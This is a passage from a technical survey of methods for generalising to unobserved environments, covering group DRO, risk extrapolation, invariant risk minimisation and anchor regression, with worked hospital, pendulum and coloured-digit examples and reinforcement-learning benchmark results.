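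$$\max_{\lambda} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) = \max_e R_e(f).$$

This holds for every predictor, so guarding against all mixtures gives the same predictor as guarding against the worst observed environment. Researchers call this objective *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO.

If a diagnostic model has an error of 0.1 at hospital A and 0.3 at hospital B, its error cannot exceed 0.3 at any hospital whose patients are a mix of A's and B's, whatever the proportions.

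The same guarantee does not cover a pendulum of intermediate length. For example, a rule could estimate a pendulum's length from its period, giving 0.25 metres for any period below 1.3 seconds and 0.75 metres otherwise. This rule has zero error on every mixture of the two training sets, but its estimate for the 0.50-metre pendulum is off by 0.25 metres.

Group DRO may offer little benefit with large networks, even for groups seen in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment with networks that could fit all their training data, in which group DRO did no better than strongly regularised *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). ERM pools the data from all observed environments and minimises the average error, and regularisation adds a penalty on overly close fits.

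### Letting the weights go below zero

Krueger and colleagues enlarge the set of mixtures by allowing slightly negative weights, a method they call *risk extrapolation*, or REx. The weights still sum to 1, but each may fall to a chosen minimum $\lambda_{\min}$ below zero. With $m$ observed environments, the worst case is

$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_e R_e(f).$$

Hospital A has an error of 0.1 and hospital B has an error of 0.3. With a minimum weight of −0.5, the weighted error is largest when A has a weight of −0.5 and B has a weight of 1.5, which gives $1.5 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.4$.

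This number can describe a real hospital. Suppose the model is wrong about every patient with diabetes and right about everyone else, which gives these two errors. Applying the same weights to the percentages of patients with diabetes gives a hospital where $1.5 \times 30 - 0.5 \times 10 = 40$ per cent have diabetes, and the model's error there is 0.4. REx extends the observed difference between the hospitals in the same direction.

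Larger negative weights can produce impossible environments. With a weight of 1.6 on hospital A and −0.6 on hospital B, −2 per cent of the patients would have diabetes. For the two pendulums, any negative weight gives some swing times a negative probability, because the two sets of measurements do not overlap. In such cases the formula does not describe an environment, although one can still use it to compare predictors. A second model for the hospitals shows how the formula changes the choice of predictor.

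| Model | Error at A | Error at B | Average | Worst observed | Extrapolated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.20** | **0.30** | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 | **0.34** |

ERM and group DRO choose the first model, but REx chooses the second, even though it has higher error at both hospitals. The second model's errors at the two hospitals are nearly equal, so they would grow less than the first model's if the difference between the hospitals became larger. Whether this robustness justifies the extra error depends on how likely such a change is.

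In practice, Krueger and colleagues prefer a simpler version that adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ERM, and a very large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal. The two models have total risks of 0.40 and 0.60 and variances of 0.01 and 0.0004, so the second has the lower penalised risk once $\beta$ exceeds about 21. Krueger and colleagues found this version more stable to train than the worst-case formula, probably because its slope changes smoothly as the risks approach equality. The slope of the worst-case formula changes abruptly whenever a different environment becomes the worst.

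They tested both versions on coloured digits. In the two training environments, 80 and 90 per cent of green digits belonged to the higher class, but in the test environment only 10 per cent did. Combining the training environments to match the test environment would take weights of 8 on the first and −7 on the second. The variance penalty scored 68.7 per cent on the test and the worst-case version 66.1, compared with 22.3 for group DRO and 17.1 for ERM. A predictor that ignores colour can score at most 75 per cent.

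Some of these scores came from tuning settings on the test environment, which an engineer could not do for unobserved conditions. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments, the advantage disappeared. On a version of the task averaged over several choices of test environment, the variance penalty scored 52.1 per cent and ERM 52.0. On three collections of photographs and drawings, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point. But REx did better than ERM on simulated robot tasks with misleading extra inputs.

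Equalising risks can also do harm when one environment is inherently noisier than the others. If a fifth of the diagnoses at hospital B were recorded at random, no model could achieve a very low error there, and REx would raise the error at hospital A to match. Krueger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that REx performs poorly when noise varies in this way.

Hidden causes can also bias REx's estimates. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, simulated an outcome influenced by a hidden quantity. The true effects of two measured quantities were 0 and 1. ERM estimated them as 0.91 and −1.02, and REx as 0.14 and 0.62. Requiring the slope of the error, instead of the error itself, to match across environments gave 0.01 and 0.95. Bellot and van der Schaar also prove that, for all the weights REx allows, the risk is at most the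 average error plus terms for differences in these slopes and in the spread of outcomes.

### A game with many rounds

Intuitively, extrapolation should be harder than interpolation, but the two worst-case formulas do not reflect this. In both, the worst weights lie at a corner of the allowed set, so the learner only has to compare a finite list of cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore study a repeated game. In each round, the player chooses a predictor with parameters $\beta_t$, an adversary chooses weights for a fixed set of environments, and the player suffers the weighted risk $f_t(\beta_t)$. The player may retrain before the next round. After $T$ rounds the player's regret is

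$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta_t) - \min_{\beta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta).$$

This regret compares the player with the best single predictor for the whole sequence, chosen in hindsight, not with the best predictor for each environment. If no single predictor has an average error below 0.4, a player with no regret may still have an average error of 0.4.

With ordinary mixtures, any method's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to $\log T$. ERM achieves this rate when retrained after each round on everything seen so far. The player therefore gains surprisingly little from knowing that the adversary can only mix a few known environments, because the rate is the same against an adversary with a far wider choice. The constant in the lower bound depends on how strongly the environments pull the predictor in different directions, not directly on how many there are.

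When some weights are negative, the combined risk may have no lowest point. Suppose the risks in two environments are $\beta^2$ and $4\beta^2$, both bowls with their lowest point at zero. Any mixture of them is also a bowl, but weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give $-0.5\beta^2$, which keeps falling in both directions. Combinations of more complicated risks can have many separate low points, and a learner that only moves downhill may settle in the wrong one.

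If the adversary can react to each choice of predictor, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks. Shrinking regret is possible if the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, but achieving it is NP-hard. This is because a fast method would also give a good approximation to the largest set of points in a network in which no two are directly linked, which no efficient algorithm can do unless P = NP.

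The experience needed increases much less. Against a sequence fixed in advance, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. ERM with a random term added to its objective reaches this rate if something else solves the hard optimisation problem in each round. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.01 takes about 650 rounds with ordinary mixtures and 10,000 with negative weights.

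Calling ERM optimal on this basis requires several assumptions. The risk in each environment must be strongly convex in the predictor's parameters, which is not true of neural networks in general. The adversary can only reweight the given environments, so it cannot introduce an intermediate pole length. The player sees each new environment and can retrain, which an engineer cannot do in zero-shot transfer. Optimality here means that no method has a better growth rate against the worst sequence. A method that uses extra knowledge, such as a relation that holds in every environment, could do much better on a particular problem.

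### Following the slope of a parameter

For pole length, the engineer can use the physics instead of mixture weights. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* assumes that a simulator supplies the derivatives of the transitions and rewards with respect to each parameter and the policy can observe the parameters.

For the pendulums, swing time rises by about 1.42 seconds per metre at a length of 0.50 metres. Extrapolating from there in a straight line predicts 1.77 seconds at 0.75 metres, where the true time is 1.74, and 2.13 seconds at 1.00 metre, where the true time is 2.01. Doubling the distance from 0.50 metres more than triples the error. The paper proves a similar result for the estimated values of actions under a fixed policy: the error is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training environment. The proof assumes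 smooth physics and a sufficiently low discount factor, so it may not apply when there is a collision or a foot slips.

Extrapolating probabilities along a straight line can make them negative, as negative mixture weights can. If a push makes the cart fall with probability 0.02, and this probability drops by 0.01 for each extra centimetre of length, it reaches −0.01 after three centimetres. The method sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1.

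### Six control tasks in 2018

Packer and colleagues conducted the classic comparison of interpolation and extrapolation in reinforcement learning. They used six simulated tasks and counted an episode as a success if the policy reached a fixed goal.

| Task | What varied | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Push force, pole length, pole mass | Balance for 195 of 200 steps |
| Mountain car | Push force, car mass | Reach the hilltop within 110 steps |
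| Acrobot | Length, mass and moment of inertia of the links | Swing the tip to a set height within 80 steps |
| Pendulum | Length, mass | Stay within 60 degrees of upright for the last 100 of 200 steps |
| Half-cheetah | Motor power, torso density, joint friction | Walk 20 metres |
| Hopper | Motor power, torso density, joint friction | Walk 20 metres |

Each task had a default version with fixed parameters, a random version that drew each parameter from a range around its default, and an extreme version that drew each parameter from outside that range. The pendulum's length, for example, was 1 in the default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in the extreme version. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme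 one.

The experiments compared the standard algorithms A2C and PPO with versions that added EPOpt, which trains on the worst tenth of runs, or RL², whose recurrent network adapts during use. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks and five repetitions. The policies without RL² had no memory.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
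|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | **64%** |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | **85%** | **85%** | 59% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Plain A2C extrapolated best, and Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments generalised better than the specialised methods. But EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn even the default tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well worst-case training extrapolates. RL² was also hard to train. The results therefore reflect the algorithms and networks of 2018 as much as the ideas behind the methods.

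The advantage of EPOpt over plain PPO also depends heavily on one task. PPO without memory never succeeded on the default pendulum and scored zero there on extrapolation, while EPOpt with PPO scored 55 per cent. If the pendulum is excluded, EPOpt averages 60 per cent on extrapolation and plain PPO averages 58, which reduces the difference from 11 points to 2. On interpolation, EPOpt keeps a lead of about 8 points, largely because it doubled PPO's success rate on the hopper.

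On the mountain car task, A2C's scores reversed the usual order. It succeeded in 80 per cent of default episodes, but scored 84 per cent on interpolation and 90 per cent on extrapolation. The extreme version includes many cars with strong engines, which reach the hilltop in far fewer steps.

### Newer tests inside and outside the range

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) avoided the mixture of training conditions in the 2018 extrapolation score in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*. They trained agents on recordings from robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested the same agents at 1.0, between the training values, and at 2.0, beyond them. The agents learned from the recordings without rewards and received their tasks only afterwards. The table gives average returns over four tasks per robot.

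| Robot | At 1.0: no memory | At 1.0: memory | At 2.0: no memory | At 2.0: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | **476** | 453 | 369 | **586** |
| Quadruped | 551 | **767** | 333 | **704** |
| Walker | **637** | 635 | 316 | **478** |

For two of the three robots, memory made little difference at values between those used in training, but it helped all three at values beyond them. Feeding the policy its last four observations and actions usually lowered its score, so the kind of memory matters. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Jeen and colleagues reported each method at the point in training where it scored highest.

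*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) added a mixed case, with one parameter inside its training range and another outside. In one task, an agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Training covered gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 and string lengths from 0.15 to 0.45. The out-of-range tests used gravity as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6, and strings as short as 0.03 and as long as 0.6. In another task, a two-legged robot walks with varying gravity and motor strength. The method estimates the environment from recent movements. The table gives the method's scores on the ball task and a variant's scores on the walking task, both for agents that received measurements instead of images.

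| Task | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Walking | 0.97 | 0.78 |

All the methods they compared scored between 0.92 and 0.97 in range, so those tests barely distinguished them. Out of range on the ball task, ordinary domain randomisation scored only about 0.20. Two agents that received the true gravity and string length scored 0.23 and 0.28, less than the agent that had to estimate them. Röder and colleagues suggest that the informed agents had overfitted to the training values. The estimating agent's advantage did not extend to out-of-range walking from images, where an informed agent did best.

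In the mixed case, the ball-in-cup score was 0.68, roughly midway between the other two. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern on a finer scale. It trained policies with two physical parameters at up to 3.0 times their default values, then tested them on a 15-by-15 grid spanning 0.1 to 4.5 times the defaults. On most tasks, returns stayed high when only one parameter exceeded 3.0 times its default, but dropped sharply when both did.

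Tests that change one parameter at a time can make a policy look more robust than it is, because several parameters may be out of range at once in use. If each of ten independent parameters has a 10 per cent chance of being out of range, two or more will be out of range about 26 per cent of the time. Packer and colleagues' extreme version had the opposite bias, because it moved every parameter out of range at once.

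Some 2026 work examines whether a policy can recognise an out-of-range environment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DADP*, train a network to summarise an environment using movements from a different episode in the same environment. The network then cannot use temporary details of the current episode to predict the next state, so the summary keeps mainly what stays constant, such as gravity. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), the summaries of environments with different masses or damping lie along a smooth curve, and out-of-range environments extend that curve instead of being scattered at random. The paper treats this as necessary for acting well out of range, but it is not sufficient, because a policy may recognise that a robot is heavier than any in training without having practised moving one that heavy.

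## Looking for what stays the same across environments

A system can ignore relations that change between environments and rely on those that do not, rather than trying to recognise each new environment. The premise is that some relation between the inputs and the outcome holds in every environment. Other relations vary, so comparing the observed environments exposes them. A predictor that uses only the stable relation should then also work in unobserved environments.

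*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can learn to identify the animal by its background and then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80 per cent of cows are photographed on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies, while the shape of a cow stays the same. An engineer who pools and shuffles the photographs, as is common practice, loses this evidence.

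Arjovsky and colleagues expect the stable relation to be the one between an outcome and its causes. In one of their examples, the outcome equals its cause plus noise, and a second input, an effect of the outcome, equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1. If the cause and the outcome's noise both have variance 10, least squares gives the cause a weight of 0.09 and the effect a weight of 0.91. When both variances are 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. A rule that uses only the cause gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, and the rule keeps working even if someone sets the effect to a million.

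### A stable feature and an unstable one

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two features. The outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature is an imperfect copy of it. Feature 1 is wrong 10 per cent of the time in every environment. Feature 2 is wrong 20 per cent of the time in one training environment, 25 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment.

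When feature 1 is +1, the outcome averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in all three environments. When feature 2 is +1, the outcome averages 0.6 and 0.5 in the two training environments and −0.8 in the test environment. A learner can detect the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 from the training data alone.

The table compares three predictors. The errors are half the average squared error, so always predicting 0 gives 0.5.

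| Predictor | Prediction when both features are +1 | Prediction when only feature 1 is +1 | Error, training 1 | Error, training 2 | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | **0.15** | **0.16** | 0.28 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | **0.18** |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | **0.15** | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Using only the stable feature makes performance 0.02 to 0.03 worse in training but 0.10 better in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find this predictor. The last row shows the predictor that the practical version of IRM finds instead.

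### The objective and its practical penalty

IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the inputs into features, and a final rule $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every observed } e.$$

The constraint requires that a single final rule, applied to the representation, be the best possible in every training environment. A representation that keeps only feature 1 passes, because the best rule multiplies the feature by 0.8 in both environments. One that keeps only feature 2 fails, because the best multiplier is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. A representation that discards everything also passes, but its error of 0.5 is too high.

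This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the final rule at the number 1 and add a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \Big\| \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big|_{w=1} \Big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment $e$ would change if one multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1. It is zero when no such rescaling would help. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM, and a large $\lambda$ enforces the condition strictly.

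The practical version succeeds on the coloured-digit problem described earlier, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed for it. In the two-feature form of this problem, the digit's shape is feature 1. It predicts the wrong label 25 per cent of the time, more often than the colour does in training, so ERM relies on the colour. The practical version finds the predictor that uses only the shape.

The penalty fails when feature 1 is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. In the first training environment, the outcome averages 0.946 when both features are +1 and 0.385 when only feature 1 is. The predictor in the last row of the table gives 0.956 and 0.294, so it is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. These two mistakes cancel when all the predictions are rescaled together, so the gradient is zero. They cancel whatever the error rate of feature 2, so the penalty would be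 zero even in the test environment, where the outcome averages 0 when both features are +1.

Adding training environments does not help if feature 2 is wrong less than 28 per cent of the time in each of them, because a strict penalty still selects the same predictor. The full version of IRM needs only two environments to find the stable predictor here.

This failure occurs only if feature 1 is wrong less than about 15 per cent of the time or more than about 85 per cent. All three predictors in the table have the same sign as feature 1, so their yes-or-no predictions are all wrong 10 per cent of the time in the test, and they differ only in how confident they are. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a coloured-digit version of the problem, the practical version did about as well as ERM in the test, although the calculation predicts that it would do worse.

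Small samples can also make strict enforcement fail. In another example, feature 1 has an error rate of 0.25 in all three training environments, and strict enforcement finds the stable predictor. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues then changed the rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and made similar changes for feature 2. No useful predictor now satisfied the condition exactly, so strict enforcement produced one that always predicts 0. A moderate penalty avoids this, but nobody knows a principled way to choose its size.

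### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments it takes to expose every unstable relation. In their model, the outcome is again +1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to it in every environment, while $d_e$ others have averages that depend on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from $E$ environments.

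If the mixture is linear and $E > d_e$, every useful linear solution to the IRM problem ignores the unstable features, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some predictor uses unstable features, satisfies the IRM constraint exactly and has lower training error than the stable predictor, so IRM selects it over the stable one.

An invented case with two unstable features shows how this happens. At hospital A, the first feature averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, and the second averages 3 and −3. At hospital B, these averages are swapped between the features. The sum of the features averages 4 in sick patients and −4 in healthy ones at both hospitals, so with equal noise it looks stable. A third hospital, where both features average 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, would reveal the instability, because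 no weighted sum of the two features has the same non-zero average at all three. Without the third hospital, IRM uses the sum, which will mislead doctors at any hospital where the signs are reversed.

Arjovsky and colleagues had given a larger count of roughly $d - r + d/r$ environments for $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$. With 10 stable and 90 unstable features spread over 1,000 inputs, and a rank of 10, their formula requires about 1,090 environments, whereas 91 are enough according to Rosenfeld and colleagues. Even 91 is far more than the two or three environments in most of the experiments described here. The count is a condition for finding the stable predictor exactly, but IRM can help with fewer environments. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues with ten unstable features and three training environments, IRM's estimates were usually orders of magnitude more accurate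 than ERM's.

The problem is worse when the mixture is not linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and all features elsewhere. With 1,000 unstable dimensions, it can match the stable predictor on all but about 3 in 100 trillion training examples, so the penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it makes nearly the same predictions as ERM. If the unstable relations are strongly reversed there, it is wrong more than 97 per cent of the time. The same construction also works against related methods, including the variance penalty of REx. The result proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that ordinary training would find it.

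Kamath and colleagues asked when a relation that is stable in training must also be stable elsewhere. The inference works if the probabilities are *analytic* functions of some parameter, which means that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. Continuity is not enough, since in one of their examples a relation holds for every parameter value from 0 to 0.25 but fails beyond 0.25. With analytic probabilities and inputs that take finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for the full version of IRM. For continuous inputs, the proof requires data from a whole region of environments.

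### A stable relation can become less useful

A relation that holds in every environment can still predict more accurately in some environments than in others. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average outcome given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature's value, but no combination of the two is stable. Predicting from the first feature gives an error of 0.47 everywhere. Predicting from the second gives an error of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. The error rises with $\theta$ because the second feature is then 0 more often, and a value of 0 doesn't help predict the outcome.

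If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second feature, which performs worse in the worst case. Requiring the whole joint distribution of the prediction and the outcome to stay the same would prevent this. But no predictor can meet that requirement if, for example, a disease is more common in some hospitals than in others.

### When ordinary training finds the same answer

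*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and ERM need in two situations. The simpler one is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the average outcome for any given input does not. For instance, one hospital may have more older patients than another, while patients with the same records face the same risk at both. Every relation the predictor needs is stable, so both methods approach the same solution.

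ERM's bound on the sample size needed to choose among $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate predictors with probability $1-\delta$ of success is proportional to $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$. IRM's bound is proportional to $\ln(4|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$ if there are many candidates. For a million candidates and $\delta = 0.01$, IRM's bound is less than 4 per cent higher.

The methods differ when one of the inputs is an effect of the outcome or shares a hidden cause with it. ERM then relies on the unstable input even with unlimited data. In the linear model that Ahuja and colleagues study, IRM approaches the stable predictor if there are enough environments and they vary enough. Halving the guaranteed distance to that predictor takes 16 times as much data. If the relation is a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of environments must also grow in proportion to $n^p$. With 10 inputs and degree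 3, that means on the order of 1,000 environments.

They tested this on four versions of the coloured digits, with up to 60,000 training examples. Under covariate shift, neither method was consistently better. IRM made fewer test errors in the other three versions, though the difference was not always large enough to be useful. When a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM was wrong 45 per cent of the time and ERM 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

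### Choosing actions by stable features

Saengkyongam and colleagues apply the idea to one-step decisions and prove that pooling the data is enough if the system observes everything relevant to the reward. Stability matters when the system can't observe something relevant, as in their example of a signal that changes sign between environments.

For each subset of the observed features, their algorithm tests whether the reward, given those features, has the same distribution in every observed environment. It then learns the best policy for each subset that passes and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so larger problems need a shortcut, such as adding or removing one feature at a time.

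The recorded actions can make a stable subset appear to fail the test. If doctors chose doses partly by an unstable feature, that feature affects the rewards through the dose. The algorithm therefore resamples the records so that the actions look as if they came from a policy that uses only the features in the subset.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the resulting policy has the best worst-case performance over all environments, including unobserved ones. Some subset of features must be stable, and any subset that is stable in the observed environments must be stable in all of them. The set of environments must also include ones in which the unstable features carry no information about the hidden quantities, because otherwise a policy that uses those features might do better. Every combination of feature values must be possible in every environment, so the theorem does not cover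 patients older than any in the data.

In simulations with one stable and one unstable feature, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained policies on 10,000 observations from two or six environments and measured their regret in new ones. The worst regret stayed limited for the policy that used only the stable feature, but grew for the policy that used both as the new environments became less like the training ones. Their test for finding the stable feature accepted other subsets of features less and less often as the sample grew from 1,000 to 81,000 observations.

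They then used records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies from person to person. The policy chose a low, medium or high dose. The records came from 21 research groups, which they sorted into four environments by the patients' race, as a stand-in for continent. They trained on three environments and tested on the fourth. The invariant policy did about as well as policies that ignored the environments, perhaps because the four environments did not differ enough.

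In a modified version, the researchers hid two genetic factors and added an artificial feature whose relation to those factors changed between environments. The invariant method now did better in most of the test environments, though in one of them it failed to exclude the artificial feature. It therefore showed a benefit only after the researchers added the kind of shift it addresses, not on the real records. The method also does not yet extend to tasks with many steps, such as balancing a pole.

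### Protection against shifts of limited size

Ignoring every unstable relation protects against shifts of any size, which may be more protection than an engineer needs. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise for linear prediction. An *anchor* is a variable that affects the data but that nothing else in the model affects, such as the label of an environment. Let $r = Y - X^{\top} b$ be the error of a predictor with coefficients $b$, and $\mathbb{E}[r \mid A]$ its average for a given value of the anchor $A$. The method solves

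$$\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big].$$

The first term measures errors within environments, and the second measures how far each environment's average error is from zero. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares, and a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on differences between environments.

In their example, a hidden quantity $H$ affects both an input $X$ and an outcome $Y$:

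$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}.$$

The anchor $A$ is +1 or −1, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising $X$ by one raises $Y$ by one, so the causal coefficient is 1. But $H$ also tends to be high when $X$ is high, so a coefficient of 2 predicts best when nothing shifts $X$. The table gives the average squared errors these equations imply when something shifts $X$ by a fixed amount.

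| Method | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore differences between environments ($\gamma = 0$) | 2 | **3.00** | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | **4.28** | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient (very large $\gamma$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** |

The causal coefficient gives the same error whatever the shift, but it has a lower error than anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ only for shifts above about 3.5. The training shifts had size 1.

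Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the anchor objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes $\gamma$ as the factor that multiplies the differences observed in the data. Because $\gamma$ applies to squared sizes, $\gamma = 5$ protects against shifts up to $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.24) times the typical size in training. The engineer still has to choose $\gamma$, which only requires guessing how much larger future shifts might be.

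The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the training environments differed. These can include shifts in hidden quantities or in the outcome itself, against which causal coefficients give no general protection. If $H$ shifts by $t$ in the example above, the error of the causal coefficient shifts by $2t$, but the error of a coefficient of 2 shifts by only $t$. A causal relation is therefore not always the best predictor in new environments.

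"Typical size" here is an average, so it can be small even when rare shifts are large. Suppose $X$ shifts by 10, up or down, in one training environment out of 100 and not at all in the others. The average squared shift is 1, so $\gamma = 5$ protects against shifts up to 2.24 but not against the shift of 10 that occurred in training. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) proposes a variant for such cases. It also shows that the original guarantee holds when the amount of noise varies between environments, provided the noise and the anchor are uncorrelated.

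### Do these methods beat well-tuned ERM?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a collection of prediction tasks and methods for comparing performance in new environments under equal conditions. Its carefully trained ERM beat all previously published results, and no specialised method in the comparison did significantly better. The paper notes that specialised methods might still improve on ERM if trained with similar care. But *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further and reports better results on DomainBed than all recent specialised methods.

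More recent results are mixed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes figures for PACS, a set of pictures in four styles. A network trains on three of the styles and is tested on the fourth.

| Method | Sketches | Average over four styles |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| Fishr | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| SAGM | **81.0%** | **86.4%** |

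IRM clearly performs worse than ERM, while two newer methods outperform ERM by about two or three points. Their lead might shrink against an ERM tuned as carefully as the one in *ERM++*.

Defenders of IRM can reply that these benchmarks may not contain the shifts it addresses. Ahuja and colleagues note that people often label pictures by looking at them, so the label depends on the picture. That makes covariate shift more likely, and under covariate shift their theory predicts a tie. Harmful unstable relations do occur in practice, however. Ahuja and colleagues cite models that were meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on signs of where the images came from.

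The reply explains why IRM might not beat ERM on ordinary pictures, but not why IRM's advantage is so fragile on tasks that contain such shifts. On the coloured digits, IRM depends on well-chosen settings, as REx did. Kamath and colleagues found that IRM had lower test error than ERM across many random settings, but the network that scored best on IRM's own training objective did notably worse on the test than always predicting 0. Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test environment to help choose their settings.

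## Factors that training never varied

Comparing environments can reveal that a relation is unstable only if the relation changed in at least one of them. A factor that stayed constant throughout training, such as the friction of the cart's track or the position of the coin in CoinRun, gives anchor regression and invariant risk minimisation no differences to use.

### Different models, identical data

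Suppose every run of the cart used a fully charged 12-volt battery. In one model of the cart, the motor always pushes with a force of 10. In another, the force is 10 times the voltage divided by 12. Both models fit every run equally well, at every pole length, but at 9 volts the first predicts a force of 10 and the second predicts 7.5.

Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same data in every observed environment. More runs at 12 volts cannot distinguish them, no matter how many pole lengths the engineer tries, but a few runs at 9 volts could. Training still produces a single policy, which may suit one model better than the other because of something as incidental as the network's starting weights.

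Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what a predictor can still guarantee in this situation. In their model, environment $e$ adds a shift $A_e$ to the features $X_e$, and the outcome $Y_e$ depends linearly on the result:

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{\star\top} X_e + \xi.$$

The true effects $\beta^\star$ and the distribution of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ are the same in every environment. Hidden causes can make the two noise terms correlated, so least squares may estimate the effects wrongly.

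Shifts in a feature between environments reveal its true effect. If one environment raises the average of a single feature by 2 and changes nothing else, and the average outcome rises by 6, that feature's effect is 3. This comparison is impossible for a feature that no environment shifted. With several features, the data determine $\beta^\star$ only along the directions in which the training environments shifted them.

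The engineer next decides how large the shifts in use may be. The *robust risk* of a predictor is its largest expected squared error over all those shifts. If they go only in directions already seen in training, every compatible model gives the same robust risk, and anchor regression can minimise it. If they include a new direction, the robust risk depends on effects that the data do not determine. Kostin and colleagues therefore also take the maximum over all models $\theta$ compatible with the training data, and call the result the *worst-case robust risk*:

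$$\mathfrak{R}(\beta) = \sup_{\theta \text{ compatible}} \;\; \sup_{\text{allowed shifts}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \beta^{\top} X)^2\big].$$

### Two features, one of which never shifted

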